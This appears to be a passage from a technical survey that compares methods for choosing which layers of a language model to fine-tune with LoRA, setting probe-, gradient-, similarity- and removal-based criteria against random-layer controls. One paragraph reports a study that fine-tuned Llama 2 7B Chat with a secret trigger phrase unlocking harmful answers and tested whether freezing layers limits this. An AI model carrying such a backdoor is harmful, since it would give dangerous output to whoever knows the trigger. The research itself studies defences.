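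The feature affects the answer. The model's preference margin, the log probability of "yes" minus that of "no", was 8.75 for the first wording and −0.625 for the second. Removing the feature's change from the second run raised the margin to 2.0, which changed the answer back to "yes" and recovered 28% of the difference. Patching ten other features recovered 8% on average. The researchers patched only this one case, so it is more an illustration than a general result.

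They then put adapters in layers 15 to 19 and trained on 500 pairs, rewarding both agreement and correct answers. On 158 test questions, the flip rate fell from 14.6% (23 flips) to 4.4% (7 flips). Accuracy went from 84.2% to 82.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain. On X-rays from a Spanish collection that they hadn't used for training, the flip rate fell from 13.6% to 7.8%.

Adapters around the located layer worked. To test whether the location mattered, they repeated the training in earlier and later layers and compared all three versions on 355 validation examples.

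| Layers with adapters | Number of layers | Trainable parameters | Average margin difference | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1.87 | |
| 0 to 10 | 11 | 4.8M | 0.26 | 86% |
| 15 to 19 | 5 | 4.4M | 0.38 | 80% |
| 25 to 33 | 9 | 7.9M | 0.70 | 63% |

All three versions removed every flip on these examples, so they can be compared only by the margin difference. Fine-tuning the early layers gave the best result on that measure, although the located feature is at layer 17.

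The comparison is uneven because the early version had adapters in more than twice as many layers as the middle one. It also had only about 0.44 million parameters per layer, while the other two had about 0.88 million. With the same rank and matrices, 11 layers should have needed 9.6 million parameters, twice the number in the table. Either the early adapters had half the rank or the table is wrong, and the paper doesn't explain which. But adapter size can't explain the whole ranking, since the late version had the most parameters and did worst.

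The margin difference is also an imperfect score, because halving every margin would halve it without changing any answers. The model that Sadanandan and Behzadan trained for agreement alone answered yes to every question and had almost no margin difference. The ablation doesn't include accuracy for each range of layers, so the early adapters might have shrunk the model's margins overall as well as making its answers more consistent. The reward for correct answers makes this less likely. Training well away from the located feature seems to have worked about as well, and possibly better.

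### The random-layer control

Sadanandan and Behzadan picked the alternative layers by hand. A random-layer control, which Magical's ablation lacks, is a more general test.

*Beyond Static Snapshots* (Henry, 2026) compares layer choices in ISOPRO, a system that has a language model attempt scheduling problems, checks the answers with a program, and trains the model on its own correct solutions. By default, ISOPRO puts adapters in eight of the 36 layers of Qwen2.5 3B. The model scored about 13% before training. Over three training runs, accuracy averaged 39.8% with the default layers and 40.7% with eight random ones. Training helped a lot, but the choice of layers made no visible difference.

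Henry's selection method picks the layers that are most active on the task. Henry calls this "activation probing", but it uses no trained classifier or labels. The chosen layers, 28 to 35, are the last eight. Because each layer adds to the residual stream, activations tend to grow with depth, so a measure of activity might choose the last layers for almost any task. The experiment therefore tests where adapters need to go, but it hardly tests linear probes.

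The experiment is also small, with three to five problems at each of six levels of difficulty. The standard deviations over the three runs were 3.5 and 2.6 points, so a difference of less than roughly 7 points could be due to chance. One advantage over a possible control for Magical is that the random and located layers would overlap less, sharing on average 1.8 of 8 layers, compared with 8 of 16 for Magical's setting in Llama 3.1 8B.

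In other experiments, carefully chosen layers did better than random ones. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) describes choosing layers with path patching, a form of patching that follows effects along particular routes through the model. With adapters in 12 of 36 layers, the chosen layers gave 25% lower perplexity than random ones, meaning the model predicted text better. The reported gap of 4.1 implies perplexities of about 12.3 for the chosen layers and 16.4 for the random ones.

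The same experiment also compared the chosen layers with the first 12 and the last 12, whose perplexities work out at about 14.0 and 15.0. Both blocks also beat the random layers, perhaps because adapters work better in neighbouring layers or because the random draw was unlucky. In either case, a probe whose scores vary smoothly across layers tends to select neighbours, so it could beat random layers without having found layers that were especially useful to fine-tune. With adapters in all 36 layers, perplexity fell to 5.75, so anyone who had the resources to train them all would have done better not to select layers.

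Choosing a good location seems to help less as more parameters are trained. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) compares chosen and random placement of individual adapter parameters. In a 3B model, chosen placement led by 3 to 4 points with 10,000 parameters, but the methods converged by 100,000. The MedGemma adapters had over 4 million parameters and ISOPRO's had 6.6 million, so both may have had far too many for location to matter much.

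Location may still affect what a model forgets. *Where to Adapt Matters* (2026) used a similarity criterion to choose which layers of Llama 3.2 1B to fine-tune on maths. The model scored only slightly higher on maths with the chosen layers than with random ones (52.2% against 51.4%). The gap was larger on commonsense questions, which measured what the model had retained (31.8% against 27.1%). This resembles the experiment with 160 places, in which the model could learn the new answers at almost any place, but training some places did less damage.

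A convincing control for a pair probe would need several random selections of layers, including blocks of neighbouring layers that start at a random depth. It would also need a learning rate tuned separately for each selection. Wang and Veitch used a rate 20 times higher for a single head than for all the heads, and a shared rate could have made the single heads look useless.

Repeated runs are the main expense. If results vary between runs by a standard deviation of 3 points, about as much as Henry's did, detecting a true advantage of 2 points with 80% probability takes about 35 runs of each kind. A larger test set would remove some of that variation for much less money.

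### An alignment loss in the middle of the model

*Probing-Guided Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Balancing Linguistic Adaptation and Safety* (Tiwari, 2025) proposes an experiment that seems well suited to this question, but it contains no measurements. It describes fitting linear classifiers to a model's attention heads and MLPs to separate the parts that adapt its style from the parts linked to unsafe output. One version of the method would then put LoRA adapters only in the first group. The abstract mentions an evaluation, but the paper lists only "expected results", so it isn't evidence either way.

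The strongest supporting case uses translations. Liu and Niehues (2025), in *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, wanted models to learn a task in a few languages and perform it in others. At each layer of Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, they averaged a sentence's token vectors and checked whether similarity alone, without a trained classifier, could pick out its translation from a set of candidates. They tested all 1,190 directions between 35 languages. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, although the average was below 50%.

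Liu and Niehues then fine-tuned the models with LoRA, alternating between training on the task and applying a contrastive loss to translation pairs at the middle layer. As in Magical, the selected layer is where the loss is applied. They don't describe restricting the adapters to particular layers.

To test whether the choice of layer mattered, they moved the loss to layer 8 and to layer 32, the last layer of Llama 3 8B. The two tasks were slot filling (extracting details such as a date or a place from a request) and translation from English. Both columns give scores out of 100 for languages that weren't in the task training, with the standard deviation of the gains across languages in brackets.

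| Where the contrastive loss acts | Slot filling | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 60.2 | 79.6 |
| Layer 8 | 58.0 (2.9) | 80.1 (5.6) |
| Layer 16 | 61.7 (2.6) | 80.7 (3.7) |
| Layer 32 | 62.0 (3.3) | 80.2 (4.2) |

The middle layer beats layer 8 on both tasks, and on slot filling, applying the contrastive loss at layer 8 is worse than not using it at all. The middle layer does about as well as the last layer, scoring 0.3 points lower on one task and 0.5 higher on the other, though its gains are more even between languages. So the measurement helped to avoid an early layer but didn't identify a clear winner between the middle and last layers. With only three locations tested and differences of half a point, the results don't support a stronger conclusion.

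The measurement may have helped because it closely matches the loss. Both average over tokens and compare texts that the model has read separately. Magical's probe and loss probably don't match in this way.

For Qwen2.5-7B, the contrastive loss raised the slot-filling score in new languages from 53.5 to 55.3, but the model's accuracy at finding translations, averaged over layers, fell from 20.9% to 20.5%. Liu and Niehues point out that accuracy was zero for many of the languages, which left little chance of a visible improvement. Still, the extra training may have helped for some reason other than better-aligned sentences.

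### What a paired-text update changes inside the model

Final scores don't show what training did to the layers. Yu (2026), in *Vernier*, examined models before and after training on paired prompts. Each pair contains the same reasoning problem, once with ordinary names and once with placeholders. For example, "husband" becomes X₂ and "alarm" becomes X₃. The probabilities and the question stay the same, so the right answer does too, but models do worse on the placeholder version.

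Yu put LoRA adapters in the attention part of every layer. The loss penalised wrong answers to either version of a problem and differences between the two predictions. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on 200 new problems rose from 62.5% to 86.8% with ordinary names, and from 54.5% to 89.3% with placeholders.

Although every layer had an adapter, most of the visible change was in the upper third of the model. In those layers, the last-token vectors for the two versions of a problem became more similar, as did the answers Yu could read from them. Patching the original model also pointed to a late layer. When Yu replaced the placeholder version's last-token vector at 80% depth with the ordinary version's, the model gave the same answer as it did to the ordinary version in 97% of cases, compared with 68.5% when the vector came from an unrelated problem.

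To test whether the model had simply learned to ignore the names, Yu trained a linear probe on the ordinary versions to predict which family of names a problem used, then tested it on the placeholder versions. The family can still be predicted there because other words from the story, such as "ringing", remain in the text. At the final layer, the probe's accuracy rose from 48.0% before fine-tuning to 69.5% after it, so the information the probe had learned to detect in the ordinary versions had become easier to detect in the placeholder versions.

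This is a problem for the rule of training the layers where a probe does best, because the probe's accuracy at the final layer was partly a result of training. Its low score there before training could have been used to argue either for training that layer or for leaving it alone. Yu didn't compare adapters in the upper third with adapters elsewhere, so the experiment doesn't show which argument is right.

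When Yu removed the penalty for different predictions from the loss, the gap in accuracy between the two versions still fell from 8.0 points to 1.0, and the probe still reached 69.0%. Training only on the ordinary versions widened the gap to 9.5 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from training the model on both versions with the right answer. Someone with labelled pairs may gain more from this than from choosing where to apply a consistency loss.

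The effect was smaller on a different set of reasoning problems, where the gap for Qwen2.5-7B shrank from 34.0 points to 24.8. The internal changes also didn't appear in every model. In Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters), the two versions' vectors became no more similar, and the gap on the training task closed in part because accuracy on the ordinary version fell.

### Why training works away from the probe's peak

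The layers whose activations change most during fine-tuning are not necessarily the most useful ones to train. In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, Billa (2026) measured how much fine-tuning changed the activations of 15 models at seven depths. In 189 of 190 standard runs, the change grew towards the output. This may be because later layers receive larger updates, so Billa also ran training in which every layer's weights changed by the same proportion.

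When layers received updates of equal size, activations in left-to-right models still changed more in layers nearer the output in seven of eight cases where the task was to predict text, but in only two of eight with contrastive losses. Where the change appears therefore depends on the loss and the size of the updates, as well as on what the layers do.

Changes also travel upwards. Suppose an adapter at layer 5 adds a small vector δ to the residual stream. All later layers receive the altered stream, and the final vector changes by approximately

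Δ = Jδ

where the matrix J describes how sensitive the final vector is to the stream at layer 5. If the right answer requires a particular change Δ, any layer can produce it as long as some δ at that layer gives that Δ. Each layer has its own J and needs its own δ. Since the residual stream passes δ on directly, as well as through the layers above, many layers will usually be able to do it.

The simplest example is a model with two weights, whose output is w₂w₁x. With w₁ = 2, w₂ = 3 and x = 1, the output is 6. If the right output is 12, doubling either weight corrects it, as does any other pair of weights whose product is 12. Measuring where the model computes the 6 can't show which weight to train, because training either one works.

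For a yes-or-no question, the requirement is even looser, because the final vector only has to give a high enough margin, not match one exact vector. A huge number of different changes can do this, which is probably why one random attention head was sometimes enough in Wang and Veitch's experiment.

A useful update, though, has to work for thousands of texts, which is harder than fixing a single input. Different texts may need different values of δ, and a layer can calculate the right one only from its input. At a very early layer, that input may not yet contain the information that distinguishes two cases. At the last layer, little computation remains to use the change or bring in information from other tokens. Both limits are consistent with the failures above, such as the loss at layer 8 in slot filling, the edits to GPT-J's last layer and the weaker results from MedGemma's late adapters.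 Several places between those extremes can work.

Early layers may have an advantage for paraphrases. Two wordings enter the model as different vectors, and each layer can turn that difference into further differences. If an adapter near the start makes the vectors more alike, the later layers receive similar inputs and the feature at layer 17 may never diverge. Adapters at layers 15 to 19 have to correct differences that have already spread. The located feature accounted for only 28% of those differences in the one case that the researchers patched. Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest this explanation but didn't test it. An easy test would be to measure the feature again after training only the early layers.

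Hase and colleagues give a similar explanation for facts, that an edit at one layer can override information the model has gathered over five or ten others. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They also see a difficulty with this idea, because swapping a transformer's layers does great damage, so where information enters the stream must matter. One possible answer is that training fits the update to its position, whereas a swapped layer still has weights suited to its old position.

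The two-weight model can also explain why changes that work equally well for the task have different side effects. Suppose a second task uses w₁x directly. Doubling either weight fixes the first task, but doubling w₁ also doubles the output of the second, while doubling w₂ leaves it unchanged. Similarly, a change to an early layer affects everything that depends on that layer. This can help the change carry over to paraphrases, but it can also disturb unrelated abilities. Yang, Tang and colleagues found roughly this trade-off between early and late layers.

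## Comparisons with other ways of choosing layers

Surgical fine-tuning means training one part of a network and freezing the rest. Lee and colleagues introduced the term in 2022 and found that the best part to train depends on how the new data differ from the old, a result Billa also cites. For corrupted images, such as blurred ones, training only the first few layers worked best. This makes sense because if the first layers learn to undo the blur, the later ones can work as before.

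If the best layers depend on the task, a researcher needs a way to find them for each new task. A pair probe is one option, but most of the several alternatives are simpler and quicker.

### What each criterion measures

A gradient lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Saket (2026), in *Aletheia*, runs five batches of task examples through the model and adds up the length of each layer's gradient:

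gₗ = Σ ‖∇ₗL(b)‖, summed over the batches b

The half of the layers with the largest gₗ get adapters. A small step of length ε in layer l lowers the loss by at most about ε‖∇ₗL‖, so gₗ ranks the layers by how fast training them would lower the loss at first. It doesn't measure how much training them would lower the loss in total, because a large gradient may shrink after a few steps. The calculation needs target texts and backward passes through the model, but it takes less than 2% of the training time.

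LS-LoRA, the method in *Where to Adapt Matters*, avoids gradients by comparing each layer's input with its output:

sₗ = average of cos(hₗ₋₁, hₗ)

The average covers the last token of each of 100 task inputs, and layers with sₗ below 0.85 get adapters. For Llama 3.2 3B, this takes 2.8 seconds. Ranking the layers with ten inputs gives almost the same order as with 1,000. Across four models and two tasks, layers with low similarity tended to have a large average squared gradient, with rank correlations between −0.76 and −0.91. LS-LoRA and Aletheia would therefore probably choose many of the same layers.

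Cosine similarity also depends on the length of the residual stream vector. Suppose a layer adds a vector of length 5 at right angles to the stream. If the stream has length 5, the similarity is 0.71 and the layer gets an adapter, but if the stream has length 10, the similarity is 0.89 and it doesn't. Because the stream tends to grow with depth, this criterion favours early layers, whereas ISOPRO's measure of activity picked the last eight.

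*Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* mentions path patching in its title, and the researchers do use patching to study trained adapters. But they choose layers with a cruder kind of removal, which sets the output of a layer's attention or MLP to zero in the untrained model:

Iₗ = average of |p − p(aₗ = 0)| + |p − p(mₗ = 0)|

Here p is the probability of the token that the intact model considers most likely. With 30 inputs and 36 layers, this takes 2,190 forward runs, or about 45 seconds for a 3B model. Unlike a probe, the method directly tests whether a layer affects the model's output. It also tends to favour the earliest layers, probably because all later layers depend on their output.

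Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, look for layers where the representation changes abruptly. They run N texts through the model and put the last-token vectors from each layer into a matrix with one row per text, after subtracting the average vector. They compare two layers' matrices X and Y using centred kernel alignment (CKA):

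CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is high if texts that are close together at one layer are also close together at the other. If a layer turned every vector by the same 90 degrees, LS-LoRA's similarity would be 0 but CKA would be 1, because the texts would still have the same relations to one another. A layer counts as critical if its average CKA with its neighbours is low.

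These critical layers are meant to be the same for every task, and for a given chat model the curve looked similar on five datasets. The removal scores varied more between tasks. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, two tasks shared about four of their top seven layers on average, compared with about two for random selections. So some important layers seem to be common across tasks, while others depend on the task.

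An earlier method, from Gu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Semantic-Aware Layer-Freezing Approach to Computation-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, measures the distance to a target meaning:

dₗ = 1 − cos(hₗ, v)

The target v is the direction that stands for the correct next token, calculated from the model's output matrix. They find the layer where d falls most and freeze everything below it, but they are inconsistent about whether that layer itself is trainable. "Meaning" here is the meaning of a single token, so it has little to do with whether two texts match. The method also assumes that a middle layer represents a token in roughly the same direction as the last layer, which may not be true.

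### Scores against random layers

LS-LoRA has the most useful comparison with random layers, because it covers four models. The researchers fine-tuned each model on mathematics, then tested it on mathematics and on three sets of commonsense questions, where fine-tuning might have made it worse. The random selections had the same number of layers as the chosen ones.

| Model | Maths: all layers | Maths: random | Maths: chosen | Commonsense: before training | Commonsense: all layers | Commonsense: random | Commonsense: chosen |
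|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 51.8% | 51.4% | 52.2% | 33.4% | 25.8% | 27.1% | 31.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.8% | 65.3% | 66.9% | 59.1% | 43.8% | 56.7% | 58.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.0% | 64.3% | 64.8% | 32.0% | 25.4% | 29.1% | 34.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 55.4% | 55.7% | 56.2% | 64.4% | 37.0% | 38.5% | 46.2% |

The chosen layers beat random ones on both measures in all four models. In mathematics, the lead averages less than a point and the results have no error bars, so they are weak evidence that the criterion finds better layers for learning the task. Fine-tuning random layers did about as well as fine-tuning all layers.

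The differences on commonsense questions are larger, but two of the four models provide little evidence. The questions have three or four options, so guessing would score about 28%. Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3 8B scored close to that before any training, so their scores had little room to fall. Llama 3 8B also rose from 32.0% to 61.7% after ordinary LoRA training on computer code. Code is unlikely to have taught it that much common sense, so it had probably learned to give answers in the expected form. The scores therefore depend on both knowledge and answer format. For the other two models, which are more informative, fine-tuning the chosen layers scored 1.4 and 7.7 points higher than fine-tuning random ones.

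The removal criterion has been through a different test, on a 36-layer model with Chinese instructions. The figures are perplexities, so lower is better.

| Layers with adapters | First layers | Last layers | Random | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 21.06 | 24.86 | 24.62 | 21.05 |
| 12 | 14.06 | 15.00 | 16.42 | 12.32 |
| 20 | 9.77 | 10.33 | 9.84 | 9.04 |
| 28 | 6.55 | 8.04 | 7.30 | 6.97 |
| 32 | 6.03 | 7.08 | 6.30 | 6.32 |
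| 36 | 5.75 | 5.75 | 5.75 | 5.75 |

Of the nine budgets the researchers tried, 12 layers gives the largest advantage over random selection, at 25%. The advantage is 13% at 16 layers and 8% at 20. Both budgets are close to half the model, the share of layers that Magical selects in Llama 3.1 8B. At 32 layers, random selection is slightly ahead. At 36, the methods tie because they all train the whole model.

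Training the first layers does as well as using the removal criterion at a budget of four, and better at budgets of 28 and 32. The criterion may therefore work largely because early layers are good places for adapters and it tends to choose them. It clearly outperforms training the first layers only at budgets of 12, 16 and 20.

In the same paper, Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 59.1% accuracy on eight commonsense tests with adapters in 8 of its 28 layers, compared with 56.9% with adapters in every layer. The experiment did not test randomly chosen layers, so the gain might come from training fewer layers rather than from which layers were chosen. The gain also disappeared in the largest model, Qwen3-32B, which scored 87.1% with adapters in the chosen layers and 87.3% with adapters in every layer.

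In *AQLoRA*, Islam (2026) ranked individual weight matrices by density, meaning the share of their weights that are close to zero. This requires no data, but it did worse than choosing matrices at random. The tests used phi-1.5, a model with 1.4 billion parameters, and gave adapters to half or 70% of the matrices under two training settings. Matrices chosen at random did better in all four cases, by 1.0 and 1.1 points with half the matrices and by 0.2 and 0.5 points with 70%. Repeated runs of a similar set-up had a standard deviation of about 0.25 points, so the smallest gap could be noise, but the gaps with half the matrices probably aren't.

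Islam also examined why the density rule did worse than random selection. The rule tends to choose matrices higher in the model, but random matrices with the same spread over depth still beat it by 0.8 to 0.9 points, so depth explained only about a quarter of the gap. The type of matrix probably explains much of the rest. When choosing half the matrices, the rule put adapters on all 24 query matrices, which help determine which tokens attention focuses on, but on only one of the 24 value matrices, which determine what information it copies from them.

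Depth can matter much more than this. Placing the 70% of adapters at the top of the model scored 71.2%, while random placement scored 75.1%. The last layers were also a poor choice in the perplexity table. Placing adapters with a pair probe that favours upper layers could therefore work worse than placing them randomly, even if the probe detects meaning perfectly.

The comparisons for the other criteria are weaker. Saket compares Aletheia only with adapters in every layer. When Liu and colleagues trained the five most critical layers of Llama 2 7B Chat, the test loss fell almost as fast as with full fine-tuning, and faster than when they trained the five least critical layers. But in this model the representation changes most between layers 8 and 14 and hardly at all after layer 15, so the experiment may mostly show that middle layers learn faster than late ones. Liu and colleagues could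 have tested this by also training random layers at matched depths.

### Where fine-tuning changes the representations

One could instead train the layers that change most during ordinary fine-tuning. In all but one of Billa's standard runs, the change was larger in layers nearer the output. Billa measured the change by comparing the average activations for 290 texts before and after training, ignoring any difference that a rotation can remove. The full study covers 240 runs with 15 models, including two that aren't transformers.

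The final layer accounted for 42% of the total change in BERT-base and 99% in GPT-2. Some runs favoured later layers by design, because they used higher learning rates there or froze the lower half of the model. But the change was also concentrated in later layers when all layers had the same learning rate.

Billa's equal-update runs, in which each layer's weights changed by 0.1% at every step, show how much of this comes from larger updates in later layers. Billa fitted a line to the change at the seven depths, so a positive slope means more change near the output. For ordinary next-token training, the results were:

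| Model | Slope, standard training | Slope, equal updates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| OPT-125M | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| CodeGen-350M | 0.272 | 0.160 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.131 | 0.000 |

Update size explains the whole slope in Pythia, about 40% of it in CodeGen and none of it in GPT-2 or OPT. In GPT-2 and OPT, the MLP runs after attention and receives its output, while in Pythia and CodeGen the two run in parallel on the same input. The difference between the two designs was smaller in models with 1.3 to 1.4 billion parameters, where the slope stayed positive in both. Across all training objectives, the slope stayed positive in 13 of 20 cases.

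Even the part that remains is a poor guide to where adapters should go, because a late layer's activations also contain the effects of every update below it. Liu and colleagues used a better test. They restored the original weights in a few neighbouring layers of a fine-tuned model and measured how much the loss rose. In five chat models, the loss rose most at the layers with low CKA, with rank correlations between −0.51 and −0.97. In the base version of Llama 2 7B, the correlation was between −0.31 and 0.15, so CKA may not be much use for a model without earlier fine-tuning.

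### Speed and memory

Adapting fewer layers saves time whether or not they are the right ones. Training runs each text forward through every layer, then carries gradients back from the output only as far as the lowest layer with an adapter. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* gives timings for adapters in about a third of the layers. A training step is 1.08 to 1.13 times as fast as with adapters in every layer if the lowest adapter is in the first layer, and 1.41 to 1.45 times as fast if it is halfway up.

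Layers below the lowest adapter always produce the same activations for the same text, so one can store and reuse them. This made the 3B and 8B models train about 1.7 times as fast over three passes through the data. A criterion that favours early layers loses most of this speedup.

Aletheia cut training time by 23.1% on average over ten models, and it was faster in all 30 comparisons. This is solid evidence that adapting half the layers saves time, but adapting a different half might have saved about as much. Even when Saket trained for 25% more steps to use up the time saved, the loss on held-out text was still higher than with adapters in every layer, at 0.368 against 0.311 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.716 against 0.648 for Llama 3.1 8B.

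Memory savings are smaller because the frozen model uses most of the memory. LS-LoRA reduced peak memory by 4% to 14%. The adapter file shrinks in proportion to the number of layers adapted, so adapting 8 of 28 layers makes it 3.5 times smaller. Magical gets none of these savings from its probe, since all its layers have adapters.

### Why fewer layers can mean less forgetting

In all four models LS-LoRA tested, adapters in random layers preserved more commonsense ability than adapters in every layer. The gain averaged 4.9 points, and choosing the layers by similarity added another 4.9, so about half of the benefit came from adapting fewer layers. For Llama 3.2 3B, adapting fewer layers accounted for 12.9 of the 14.3 points gained.

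The likely reason is that the model's weights change less in total. AdamW, the optimiser in these experiments, scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, so with the same learning rate and number of steps, an adapter's weights change by roughly the same amount whether or not other layers have adapters. Suppose each adapter disturbs the model's behaviour on unrelated questions by an amount s. If the disturbances from n layers all point the same way, the total is ns, and if they are uncorrelated, it is about s√n. Halving the number of layers then reduces the total by between 29% and 50%.

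This wouldn't hold if the trained layers changed more to make up for the ones left out. If two layers each had to change twice as much as each of four, the total disturbance could stay the same or even grow. In the mathematics experiments, though, the model learned the task about as well with adapters on random layers as with adapters on all layers, so the extra adapters may have added little except disturbance.

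If the explanation is right, other ways of limiting how far the weights move should help too. The researchers trained adapters in every layer with a penalty for moving the weights from their starting values. Averaged over the four models, this retained 38.2% on the commonsense questions, compared with 37.9% for random layers and 33.0% for all layers without the penalty. In mathematics, the penalised models scored 1.7 points lower than those trained on random layers, mostly because of the 1B model. The comparison doesn't include a lower learning rate or fewer steps, which might also have worked.

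Liu and colleagues found something similar when they tried to stop a model from learning bad behaviour. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on examples in which a secret phrase unlocks harmful answers. With every layer trainable, 35.0% of its answers to harmful requests got the worst possible rating. Freezing the five layers ranked least critical by the criterion reduced this to 17.7%, and freezing the five ranked most critical reduced it to 9.0%. Freezing the least critical layers therefore gave about two thirds of the improvement that freezing the most critical ones did.

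Not every experiment showed less forgetting. Aletheia's average change in general knowledge was almost the same as with adapters in every layer. But each test had only 200 questions, so a single score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the tests could easily have missed a modest benefit.

### Where the pair probe fits

A pair probe is slower than most of these methods because the model has to run on every pair. Magical's collections would give about 25,000 pairs if each matching pair were joined by one mismatched pair, while LS-LoRA needs only 100 inputs. Nobody has to label the pairs by hand, since the researcher already knows which texts belong together.

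Probing takes more work than the other methods, but its measurement concerns meaning. The other criteria would give a layer the same score whether it was handling the content of a medical abstract or its punctuation. The probe could therefore be a better guide to where a contrastive loss belongs, which is how Liao and colleagues use it. The other methods are used to decide which weights to train or freeze. A fair comparison would apply Magical's contrastive loss in layers chosen by the probe, by input-output similarity and at random, with the same number of layers each time. The closest existing test of probe-based selection is Wang and Veitch's, in which random attention heads often did as well as those the probe chose once training had optimised the edits.

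| Criterion | What it measures | Needs labels or target texts? | Needs gradients? | Random-layer control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size (Saket) | How fast the loss would start to fall | Yes | Yes | No |
| Input-output similarity (*Where to Adapt Matters*) | How much a layer turns the vector it receives | No | No | Yes, and the chosen layers did better in four models |
| Removal (*Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*) | How much the prediction depends on a layer | No | No | Yes, and the chosen layers did better with up to 28 of 36 layers |
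| Representation similarity (Liu and colleagues) | How much a layer changes which texts are close together | No | No | No, only a comparison with the least critical layers |
| Distance from the target (Gu and colleagues) | How far a layer moves the vector towards the correct next token | Yes | No | Picks only a cut-off, so the fair control is a random cut-off |
| Weight density (Islam) | The share of a matrix's weights that are close to zero | No | No | Yes, and random matrices did better in all four cases |
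| Pair probe (Liao and colleagues) | How well a linear classifier can tell matching texts from mismatched ones | Yes, match labels | No | No |
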